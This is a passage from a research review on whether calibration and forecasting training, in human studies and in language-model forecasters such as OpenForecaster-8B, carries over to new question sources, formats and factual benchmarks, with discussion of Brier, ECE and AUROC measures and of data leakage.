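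Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report a more encouraging result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They gave business students generic calibration training that took less than 30 minutes, and 153 students then made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and their analysis matched similar students after the fact, which gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups.

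### Hubbard's trivia training

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, has done the most to popularise calibration training for business. In a typical workshop, according to the technology magazine Baseline, participants spend half a day answering general-knowledge questions and stating their confidence in each answer. Hubbard told the magazine that after a few rounds people learn "what a 90% confidence level actually feels like". He has trained more than 1,000 people since 2001 and reports that 80% of them become perfectly calibrated on trivia within a few hours.

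Hubbard also claims that the training improves predictions about the real world. His evidence includes a 1997 comparison in which trained analysts gave better probabilities for 20 predictions about the IT industry than executives who had not taken the training. But he didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and analysts who follow an industry for a living may be better at judging such predictions even without the training.

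A reader of Hubbard's book asked him for published studies and described his answer in a forum post, *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*. Hubbard referred the reader to his own book, Wikipedia and the book *Superforecasting*. A commenter on an earlier version of the post suggested other evidence, including the oil company Shell's program to train its geologists to give calibrated forecasts of where they would find oil. The reader replied that Shell had trained and tested its geologists on the same kind of question, and that Hubbard had not provided the data behind his own claims.

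Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), later independently tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and has six rounds of questions with feedback. It also teaches people to check a probability by imagining that they can bet on either their answer or a wheel, with a $1,000 prize if the answer is right or if the wheel stops in a winning area. The winning area's share of the wheel equals their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers to bet on the answer should raise their confidence, and anyone who prefers the wheel should lower it. Another exercise is to assume that an answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

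Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right number. All the questions were about city populations. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course, and training improved them considerably. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident and became more so. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because underconfidence on the true-or-false questions offset the overconfidence that remained in the ranges.

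Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06). Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident and didn't make them better at judging when they were right. They note that the course covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, so a more balanced one might do better. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously explain why analysts moved closer to perfect calibration on one task and further from it on the other.

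### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, the research behind *Superforecasting*, provides much stronger evidence that training can improve forecasts. It was one of five university teams in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. The project recruited volunteers to forecast political and economic events and randomly assigned some of them to training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the approach. Trained forecasters learned to watch for common biases, check how often similar events had happened in the past, and use simple methods such as averaging several estimates.

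The training took less than an hour. Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6–11% lower (better) than those of untrained forecasters, and the benefit of a single session lasted through the tournament year.

This shows that a short course can help with forecasts on many topics, but the researchers measured only forecasting, not whether trainees became better calibrated about trivia, their memories or their work. The course also taught much more than calibration, including how to analyse political questions, and the researchers could not tell which parts had helped.

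Better calibration probably explains only some of the gain. The project's forecasters were only about 3 points overconfident on average, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point. If every forecast were 3 points too high, the error would add 0.03², or 0.0009, to the Brier score, far less than the improvement of 0.012 to 0.022 in the example. Errors are rarely so uniform, and larger ones at high confidence would add more, but the trained forecasters had probably also become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

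### What the human studies imply for models

Like most people, many language models start out overconfident, so lower confidence alone can improve their scores. The experiments on people show how to distinguish this from better judgment. If training has taught a model to judge its own answers better, its confidence should fall where it was too high and rise where it was too low. A fair test therefore needs both easy and hard questions, preferably including some on which the model was underconfident before training.

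However, forecasting training for models is very different from the training in these studies. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's most experienced trainees made 2,200 judgements and saw summaries of their performance, but the experimenters never told them which answers were correct. Forecasting training rewards a model for both correct answers and accurate confidence, so it can improve both at once. Stone and Opel's students received either knowledge or calibration feedback, but not both.

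People also have to notice that a lesson from one task applies to another. A model doesn't need to make that connection deliberately, because it uses the same weights for every task. But shared weights don't guarantee transfer, because a model can learn to behave one way when a prompt looks like a forecasting question and another way when it doesn't, just as the engineers gave wider ranges for trivia but not for petroleum.

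None of these experiments tested whether practice at forecasting makes people's confidence about facts better calibrated, which is the direction of transfer that matters most for forecasting training. *The Psychology of Confidence* (Perceptronics, 1983), the final report of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's research programme, provides some indirect evidence that it might. In three experiments, people predicted events of the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and their confidence followed almost the same pattern as other people's confidence about past facts of similar difficulty. People therefore seem to judge their certainty about the future and the past in much the same way, but nobody in those experiments was trained on one and tested on the other.

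## Do the gains carry over to new kinds of forecasting questions?

A model trained on forecasting questions might improve only because it learns patterns in those questions, such as how rarely the events in them happen. That gain could disappear when someone else writes the questions. If the model instead learns to weigh evidence better, the gain should carry over to questions from other sources, in other formats or on other topics. If training on one set of forecasting questions doesn't help with another, there is little reason to expect it to help with chemistry or law.

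### How Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B

The best-documented trained forecaster is OpenForecaster-8B, which Chandak and colleagues made from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their questions came from articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025, with Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplying about three quarters. One language model wrote up to three questions per article. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. It then chose the best question from each article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. The team also removed questions with numerical answers, leaving roughly 52,000 questions. About 45% of these asked for a person's name and 20% for a place. To check the questions, the team gave each one to a larger model along with its source article, and the model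 answered 95% correctly.

This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Training on the raw questions made the model a worse forecaster, which *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, attributes to shortcuts. Training on 30,000 questions without the giveaways improved its forecasts, and training on only 10,000 fully filtered questions, all from Forbes, improved them more in a third of the training steps.

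The team added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus in separate batches at the end of the training data. They found this separation crucial for good results on yes/no questions, which would have made up fewer than 10 of the 256 questions in each batch if mixed in at random. Each prompt contained a random number of excerpts from earlier news, from zero to five, so that the model would learn to cope with different amounts of evidence. Sorting the questions by date instead of shuffling them made no notable difference.

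For free-form questions, the reward was one point for a right answer plus the Brier reward. The extra point cut "Unknown" answers from about 40% of samples to 4%. With it, a model that raises its chance of being right on a hard question from 5% to 10% increases its expected reward by 0.0575 instead of 0.0075, so it gains more from looking for a better answer. On the validation questions, the combined reward led to higher accuracy than the Brier reward alone and the same average Brier reward, so the model had started guessing more often without becoming overconfident.

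### Questions from new sources

The main test used 302 free-form questions about events from May to August 2025. They came from Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which had supplied training questions. The team started with 1,000 questions, kept those that a model with a search tool could answer and whose outcome dated from the test period, and then checked the remaining questions by hand.

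OpenForecaster-8B earned a higher average Brier reward on these questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. It was also more accurate than the much larger Qwen3-235B, though somewhat less accurate than several other large models. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25 percentage points. The standard error with 302 questions is under 3 points, so chance can't explain the gain. But Llama started from a low score and, unlike Qwen3, had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of its gain may have come from learning to reason before answering. Scores fell gradually from May to August, as the events moved further from the models' training data, but the trained models scored higher than their untrained versions throughout.

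Questions based on a different newspaper are only a mild test of whether the gains carry over when a language model still writes them to the same guidelines. Chandak and colleagues also tested models on 86 yes/no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX, an independent forecasting benchmark. OpenForecaster-8B had the highest accuracy by a wide margin and close to the best Brier score, but with so few questions the standard error is about 5 points. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it beat larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS-120B did much better than all of them. OpenForecaster-8B's advantage over GPT-OSS-120B on the team's own questions didn't carry over to Metaculus.

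Turtel and colleagues found better transfer from generated questions to human-written ones. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated yes/no questions, and its Brier score fell by 0.068 on the 293 Metaculus questions but by 0.045 on 500 new generated ones. They suggest the gain was larger on Metaculus because its questions cover more prominent events, which get more news coverage. Calibration carried over less completely, with ECE roughly halving on Metaculus but falling by about two thirds, to 0.060, on the generated questions.

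Mantic, a forecasting start-up, has run two similar experiments with larger models, using a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the first, from March 2026. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 generated yes/no questions, each with research that other AI agents had already collected. Mantic then tested the model on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, using a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. When Mantic left out the research and its own forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

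However, that test is flawed because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period and the months after it. None of the test questions appeared in training, but training on events from late 2025 could still have taught the model how some of the spring's questions turned out.

Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports the second experiment, which used numerical questions and an agent that did its own research. Mantic first looked for training questions on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved there in 2026, but only about 3,900 were left after Mantic removed duplicates, trivial questions, and questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices. So it generated 45,000 questions from the news. One asked how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry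 would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by the end of June 2026.

During training, the agent's score rose on both new generated questions and questions from the three public sites. On 200 numerical questions from after its knowledge cutoff, it was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The cutoff was 15 September 2026, so the agent's earlier training data may have included the answers to some of the forecasting questions it was trained on, including the one about the vessels. That could have made the forecasting training less useful, but it wouldn't inflate the results on later events.

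It is harder to tell how much of this gain came from real outcomes, because Mantic based part of the reward on how closely the agent's forecast matched one from a group of leading models. Mantic did this to reduce the noise from single events. In its simulation of the problem, an overconfident forecast beat a well-calibrated one in 60% of cases, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. The mixed reward makes such chance results less harmful, but it also teaches the agent to imitate the leading models.

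### From one format to another

OpenForecaster-8B was trained on both free-form and yes/no questions, so its results on FutureX and Metaculus don't show that free-form practice helps with yes/no questions. To separate the effects of the two, Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each. They tested the copies on 207 free-form questions from The Guardian and on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

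| Training questions | Brier reward on free-form questions | Result on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | (starting point) |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | no improvement |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | improved |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | improved |

Free-form training also raised free-form accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%, or about six more correct answers out of 207. That gain could be chance, but the Brier reward changed more clearly. Training on each format mainly improved forecasts in that format, and training on a mixture of the two gave the best balance. The team concludes that training on yes/no questions alone hurts free-form forecasting, although the free-form Brier reward rose slightly after that training.

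This may be partly because low confidence means different things in the two formats. Zero confidence is always safe on a free-form question, but on a yes/no question, a probability of zero means the event certainly won't happen, and it earns the worst possible score if the event does happen. A model that has learned to be cautious in one format may therefore not be cautious in the other.

But the two sets of training questions differed in more than format. The free-form questions came from Forbes articles, which resemble the Guardian articles used to create the free-form test. The yes/no questions came from Manifold, where many questions are about users' personal lives. The Manifold questions also covered the previous five years, so the model may have earned some of its reward by remembering events from before its cutoff. A cleaner experiment would turn the same recent articles into both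 kinds of question.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, found that training on yes/no questions helped with other formats. Their system collects questions about the next day's events from 72 websites, lets an agent search the web and state a probability, and gives the reward once the outcome is known. They trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days on 500 questions a day. The system discarded any question whose outcome it couldn't find on schedule, which was about 36% of questions over the five days they measured. At that rate, the full eight days would yield around 2,600 usable questions.

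The team then compared the trained and untrained agents for five days on a daily benchmark of yes/no, multiple-choice and numerical questions. All three agents scored higher overall after training, and some trained agents beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. The benchmark has at most 50 questions a day, of which at most five are yes/no, but its four question types count equally toward the score. One more correct yes/no answer can therefore raise the day's overall score by 5 points out of 100. The comparison of trained and untrained agents includes only overall scores, so some of the improvement may come from the yes/no questions, the kind the agents were trained on. The benchmark also doesn't require probabilities, so it can't show whether calibration carried over to the new formats.

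FutureWorld's agents could also learn to search, which is useful in every question format. Chandak and colleagues gave every model the same articles, so training could change only how a model read them and what it concluded. An agent that learns to find the latest hog price or football news will do better whether it has to give a probability, a letter or a number. Searching well probably helps more with questions about tomorrow than with questions about next month, since the latest figures are often close to the answer. Han and colleagues also let the agents read betting odds, which they acknowledge could give agents a substantial advantage. Learning to look up odds would help with many formats without making the model any better at judging evidence.

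*AlphaBet* tests a model that trained without search and then had to use it. The researchers applied Chandak and colleagues' training recipe to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and then gave the trained model search tools. They also trained their own agent on 1,028 Polymarket events, and this agent searched throughout training. The Brier scores below sum the squared errors over all possible answers, so they can be as high as 2.

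| | Brier score on Polymarket events | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained without search | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| Trained with search | 0.626 | 0.528 |

The model that trained without search got worse on one test and better on the other, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. It also made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. The agent that trained with search improved on both tests, including FutureX, which wasn't the source of its training questions.

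But better searching explains only a small part of that agent's gain. When the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When they kept the model reading the articles the same and switched to the articles the trained agent had found, the score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. So the agent mostly learned how to turn evidence into probabilities, and FutureWorld's agents may have learned some of this too.

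### An outside test on Kalshi

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenForecaster-8B and Turtel and colleagues' model on questions that neither model's developers had chosen. One set contained 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and the other contained 3,208 from Kalshi. Each entry in the table gives the original model's score, followed by the trained model's.

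| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster-8B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.185 → 0.157 | 0.164 → 0.084 | 0.633 → 0.663 |
| OpenForecaster-8B, Kalshi | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.116 → 0.093 | 0.609 → 0.632 |
| Turtel and colleagues' model, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.158 → 0.137 | 0.111 → 0.046 | 0.661 → 0.677 |
| Turtel and colleagues' model, Kalshi | 0.238 → 0.258 | 0.097 → 0.159 | 0.651 → 0.638 |

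OpenForecaster-8B's gains carried over to Kalshi but were smaller there. Turtel and colleagues' model did worse than the original on all three of these measures, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

The most likely reason is that events happened more often in one set than in the other. In the Metaculus and Polymarket set, 83% of the questions resolved to "no". A forecaster who always answered 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141, which is better than OpenForecaster-8B's and almost as good as the other trained model's. So a model could improve a lot on this set just by lowering its probabilities. On Kalshi, where over half the questions were about finance, "yes" was probably much more common. Methods fitted to the first kind of question picked the right side about 83% of the time there but only about 60% on Kalshi. If Turtel and colleagues'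 model had mostly learned to expect "no", it would do well on the first set and badly on Kalshi.

The AUROC is more informative, because lowering every probability by the same rule doesn't change it. OpenForecaster-8B's AUROC rose by 0.030 on the first set and 0.023 on Kalshi, so it became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones on both. The other model's AUROC rose by 0.016 on the first set but fell by 0.013 on Kalshi. The two models differ in size, training data, question format and reward, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

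In the same study, simple corrections to a model's probabilities improved calibration on some questions but worsened it on others. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are standard methods that compare past forecasts with outcomes, then replace each stated probability with a corrected one, whatever the question. Platt scaling uses a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a series of steps. On Metaculus and Polymarket, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the untrained Qwen3-32B from 0.111 to 0.079, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.040. On Kalshi, Platt scaling raised it from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141.

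A correction that fixes overconfidence on one set of questions will cause underconfidence if applied to another set where the original probabilities were accurate. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees faced the same risk when they learned to lower their probabilities on questions of a single difficulty level.

Dai and colleagues propose the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which adjusts its correction to each question. A small language model with 1 billion parameters reads the question and another model's forecast, then produces a range of plausible probabilities for the event. The average of that range becomes the new forecast. They trained the small model on 7,824 resolved questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. Unlike a single outcome, the spread shows whether people agreed on a probability of, say, 60% or were deeply divided about it.

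On Kalshi, the calibrator reduced the untrained Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.059 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.116 to 0.061. It does not change the model and takes much less compute than forecasting training, yet it gave Qwen3-8B better calibration and a better Brier score than OpenForecaster-8B, which was trained on forecasting questions. OpenForecaster-8B was still better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.632 against 0.620. For Qwen3-32B, the calibrator was better than Turtel and colleagues' training for both calibration and discrimination. It raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.658, while the training lowered it to 0.638. Forecasting training and the calibrator can also be combined. On Metaculus and Polymarket, applying the calibrator to OpenForecaster-8B's forecasts raised its AUROC further, from 0.663 to 0.690.

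### Conditional, rare and long-range questions

All of these tests use questions about what will happen. Conditional questions are about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Questions about whether one event would cause another are harder still. A bad economy could both help the Democrats win and lead to a recession, so a recession could be more likely if they win even though their victory did nothing to cause it.

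The real world provides little data for testing such forecasts, because each event, such as an election, has only one outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds instead. The researchers pause a simulation, describe its state in a report, and replay it from that point up to 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which something happens estimates its true probability, so they can score a forecast against that estimate without waiting for an outcome or relying on a single one.

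One of their simulations is FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. They asked 24 general-purpose models for the probability of an event, then told the models something else that would happen later in the game and asked again. When the new fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about 90% of the time. But the changes were often too large or too small, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. None of the models beat a simple baseline that ignored the new fact and used the average probability of similar events in other games.

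Most of the models' error came from not knowing how these games usually develop, rather than from the conditions. The average squared gap between their revised forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for the baseline, which had data from games the models never saw. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the new fact, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. In a simulated epidemic, where disease spreads in familiar patterns, all 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored a vaccination campaign.

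Rare events were a more consistent weakness. In a city-building simulation, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. Training with a Brier reward may do little to correct the smaller of these errors, because forecasting 5% for an event with a true probability of 1.5% lowers the expected reward by only about 0.001 per question. The same error would more than triple the price of insurance against the event.

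These were general-purpose models, so the results show where there is room for improvement but not whether forecasting training would provide it. Lee, Merrill and colleagues suggest training on simulated worlds as a next step. Mantic already uses its trained agent for conditional forecasts. In a demonstration that Thinking Machines published, the agent took 50 scenarios and forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every S&P 500 company, both if each scenario happens and if it doesn't. Only half of these 100,000 forecasts can ever be compared with what happened, because each scenario will either happen or not.

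Long-range forecasts are also largely untested. The questions that Turtel and colleagues used looked ahead by days or weeks, and FutureWorld's by a single day. Chandak and colleagues asked their model about events up to 2028, but so far they can check only whether its probabilities are consistent with each other. In FreeCiv, the general-purpose models underestimated growth over long periods. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, they gave values that should have been exceeded 25% of the time, but 56% of outcomes exceeded them. The models made the same error when forecasting past measles cases in the United States.

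Practising longer-range forecasts seems to help at ranges of a few weeks. *AlphaBet* trained one copy of its agent on a single forecast date for each event and another on about four dates per event. The second copy's Brier score was better by 0.017 on forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 on those made more than two weeks ahead. Extending this to years is much harder. To practise five-year forecasts on resolved questions, a model must have no training data from the last five years, so developers would have to start from an old and much weaker model or build a new one from old text alone.

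## Do the gains carry over to questions that are not about the future?

Only one published experiment seems to test this directly. Chandak and colleagues report that OpenForecaster-8B was also better calibrated on factual questions, academic exams and graduate-level science after training on forecasting questions. They don't claim that it got more answers right. The result is encouraging, but they describe it in only a few sentences and a chart, and they don't say in the text how large the gains were or how they measured calibration.

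### Three tests without news articles

SimpleQA has over 4,000 short factual questions, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. OpenAI wrote it to be hard for its own models. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects, from law to physics, most of them with ten options. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Experts wrote the questions to be so hard that people with doctorates in other fields usually get them wrong, even with web access.

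Chandak and colleagues gave the models no news articles for these tests. They compared Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting training, so any real difference comes from something in that training.

On SimpleQA, the main uncertainty is whether the model remembers a fact correctly, while on GPQA-Diamond it is often whether the model has made a mistake in its reasoning. Hua worried that a good forecaster might still be poorly calibrated about its own work. GPQA-Diamond comes closest to testing that, but it is by far the smallest of the three tests.

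### How the claim has changed

Chandak and colleagues have become more cautious about what their training achieves. In a 2025 workshop abstract, they wrote that the training "reduces hallucinations, as measured using SimpleQA". The abstract describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a dataset called NewsCast and gives no figure for the reduction.

The full paper of December 2025 claims instead that better calibration carries over to all three benchmarks. It mentions reducing hallucinations only as a possible use of that calibration, for example by replacing very unlikely answers with "I do not know". The abstract of *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version, keeps the claim about calibration and leaves out hallucinations. A model can become better calibrated without hallucinating less if it gives the same wrong answers but assigns them lower probabilities.

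The claim that the gains carry over has never included accuracy. A chart in an appendix to the full paper shows accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but it labels the changes in relative terms, which are easy to misread. A rise from 4% to 5% on SimpleQA would be a relative gain of 25% but only one more right answer in every hundred. A rise from 60% to 61% on GPQA-Diamond would also be one percentage point, but a relative gain of less than 2%.

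There is little reason to expect training on forecasting questions to cause a large change in accuracy on other questions, since a model won't learn chemistry from news articles about politics and business. Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other benchmarks, including SimpleQA and GPQA, its calibration improved but its accuracy didn't.

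Training on forecasting questions could also make a model worse at other tasks. Chandak and colleagues limited this with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. They capped each training response at 8,192 tokens, or pieces of words. A model that learns to finish its reasoning within that limit could do worse on science problems that need longer working, but this is speculation.

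### Why the measure of calibration matters

The two most likely measures are ECE and the Brier reward, which the team uses for free-form answers throughout the paper. Lower confidence alone can improve either, and the Brier reward also rises when the model gets more answers right.

A short calculation separates these effects. Sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence. If a group has confidence q, and a share a of its answers are right, its average Brier reward is 2aq − q². This equals a² − (q − a)². Averaging over all the groups gives

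average Brier reward = (overall accuracy)² + variance of accuracy between groups − average squared gap between confidence and accuracy

The variance reflects discrimination, because it is large when confident answers are right much more often than doubtful ones. The squared gap reflects miscalibration.

Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 hard questions right. Before training, its stated confidence is 0.9 on 50 of the questions, and it gets 15 of those right. Its stated confidence is 0.7 on the other 50, and it gets 5 of those right. The table shows three ways training could change the model's confidence without changing its answers.

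| | ECE | Brier reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.66 |
| Lowers every confidence by 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| States 0.2 for every answer | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| States 0.4 on 50 questions (20 right) and 0 on the rest (none right) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

All three changes bring the ECE to zero. The Brier reward rises by 0.35 even when the model states a confidence of 0.2 for every answer, which no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It rises only slightly more, by 0.39, when the stated confidence distinguishes them much better than before. On a hard test like SimpleQA, either measure could therefore improve a lot just because the model states lower confidence.

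Accuracy affects the Brier reward more on an easier test. If a model gives every answer the same confidence and stays perfectly calibrated as its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its Brier reward rises from 0.36 to 0.49.

Under this formula, a model that gives every answer the same confidence can't score above the square of its accuracy, so a higher score means that its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues' copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 free-form questions, got 22.4% of the Guardian forecasting questions right. The square of 0.224 is 0.050, and the model's Brier reward was 0.086, so its confidence did help separate right forecasts from wrong ones. Running the same check on SimpleQA would require the trained model's accuracy and Brier reward there. The check wouldn't show whether training had improved discrimination, since the untrained model's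 confidence may have separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, even if it was too high overall.

The measures can disagree. In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to imitate the forecasts and reasoning of xAI's Grok-3-Mini on 10,000 questions before giving it the usual reinforcement learning. Adding the imitation stage led to higher accuracy and much better calibration on the forecasting test, but a slightly lower Brier reward. According to the formula, that can happen only if the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

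*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on other subjects and reported ECE and AUROC separately. On SimpleQA, a rival method had a lower ECE, but *CALIBER*'s method had a higher AUROC. Which method is better therefore depends on the measure, and AUROC is the more useful one for deciding which answers to trust.

### How close the tests are to the training questions

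SimpleQA differs from OpenForecaster-8B's training questions in subject but shares much of their format. Most of the training questions have answers of one to three words, usually names or places, and SimpleQA also asks for short answers such as names, places and dates. The SimpleQA prompts contained no news articles, but neither did some of the training prompts.

Some of the training may have been practice at recalling facts. The training questions resolved from January 2024 onwards, but the Qwen3 models' original training data may extend to June 2024, so it may include the outcomes of some of the events. A model that partly recalls the outcome of an event from March 2024 has to judge how reliable its recall is, much as it does on SimpleQA.

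The answers to other questions in the dataset were public long before the questions resolved. One asks which country would host COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025. Brazil had announced in 2023 that it would. A model that knows this can answer from memory instead of forecasting. Some of the reported transfer to SimpleQA could therefore be ordinary improvement at recalling facts, which the training already included. A new training run could largely rule this out by using only questions from 2025 and removing those whose answers were public by 2024.

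Gains on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are better evidence of transfer because these tests are less like the training data, which has few questions that require calculation or scientific knowledge. Both tests also normally list answer options. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, far more often than a guess at the name of a future minister, which is almost certainly wrong. If the model had only learned to state very low probabilities whenever it was unsure, it could become underconfident on these tests.

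The improvement on these tests is a little surprising, because training on free-form questions alone didn't improve the same model's yes/no forecasts, which are closer to the training task than physics questions are. One possible explanation is that OpenForecaster-8B also trained on 2,000 yes/no questions. Another is that the untrained model was so overconfident about science that almost any reduction in confidence helped. Comparing AUROC before and after training would help show whether the model became less confident overall or got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

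### How much could be chance?

Even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero on a small test, because the share of right answers in each confidence group varies by chance. Suppose the model gives one answer per question and its answers are spread evenly over ten groups. On GPQA-Diamond, each group would have about 20 answers, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. The figure would be about 0.015 on SimpleQA and 0.01 on MMLU-Pro, which have far more questions.

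This luck affects some models more than others. If all of a model's answers on GPQA-Diamond fell into a single group, luck would produce an expected ECE of only about 0.03. ECE can therefore improve by 0.04 just because a model's confidence varies less, which makes ECE a less useful measure. Chandak and colleagues usually collect three answers to each question, but this removes only part of the noise, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

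Chandak and colleagues describe one final training run, so it's unclear how much their result would change if they repeated the training. Testing the model on more questions wouldn't show this. The run took about 1,000 hours of H100 computing time, or roughly five days on eight chips. Levy's two runs with the same settings gave very different results. Chandak and colleagues avoided the flaw in his training algorithm, so their results may well vary less between runs, but checking that would require a second run.

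The result may also be specific to Qwen3-8B. The team trained Llama and Gemma models too, but discusses only their forecasting. Qwen3-8B had already been through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards right answers regardless of the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found that this kind of reward makes calibration on other tasks worse than it was before training. Forecasting training might have restored calibration that Qwen3-8B lost in its earlier training, in which case it would help less with a model that had no such loss. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good test because it had no such earlier training.

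Chandak and colleagues also did not train a comparison model with the same reward on questions that are not about the future. Damani and colleagues' model, which was not trained on forecasting questions, also became better calibrated on SimpleQA and GPQA. Chandak and colleagues' result therefore shows at most that training on forecasting questions is one way to improve calibration on other questions.

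### Tests of other trained forecasters

Most developers of trained forecasters have tested them on more forecasting questions. *AlphaBet* compares its agents on Polymarket events and FutureX. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* uses 1,265 Polymarket questions. Lightning Rod's *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* describes a test of a model the company trained from Qwen3-32B. The company collected forecasts on 251 open questions on 25 July 2025 and scored them a month later. Because the questions were still open, their answers could not leak to the model, but the test did not measure performance on questions about facts or science.

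Sarfati and colleagues, who study a trained forecaster called Eternis-Forecaster, include an experiment on maths, but for a different purpose. They take a model that has already had calibration training and test whether a probe can find signs of a right or wrong answer that the model's stated confidence does not reflect.

Rewarding sound reasoning might transfer more widely than rewarding outcomes. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained forecasting agents on grades from another language model instead of on outcomes. They did this because they had examined 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 live Polymarket questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors reached the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The language model graded each stage of an agent's work, including its searches, its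 use of evidence and the basis for its probabilities. Serious faults, such as inventing facts, earned the lowest possible reward.

On 229 questions from ForecastBench, this training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 in the better of two versions. Habits such as checking sources and separating facts from assumptions should be useful well beyond forecasting. But Chai and colleagues used three benchmarks made up entirely of forecasting questions, so their results can't show whether the agents keep those habits on other tasks.

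Independent researchers, such as Dai and colleagues, have also focused on forecasts. In their August 2026 survey, Xu et al. report that OpenForecaster-8B's developers have tested its calibration on other tasks, but that it has not yet been tested in expert tournaments or real-money trading. Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the experiment on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

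Researchers could rerun the three benchmarks fairly easily and report accuracy, ECE and AUROC for each without training anything. The benchmarks have about 16,500 questions in total, which is a small job for a model of this size. The code, *OpenForecaster* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2026), is licensed for anyone to reuse, and Chandak and colleagues have also published the trained model and its data. Training a comparison model on ordinary factual questions would take more compute, probably about as much as the original 1,000 chip-hours.

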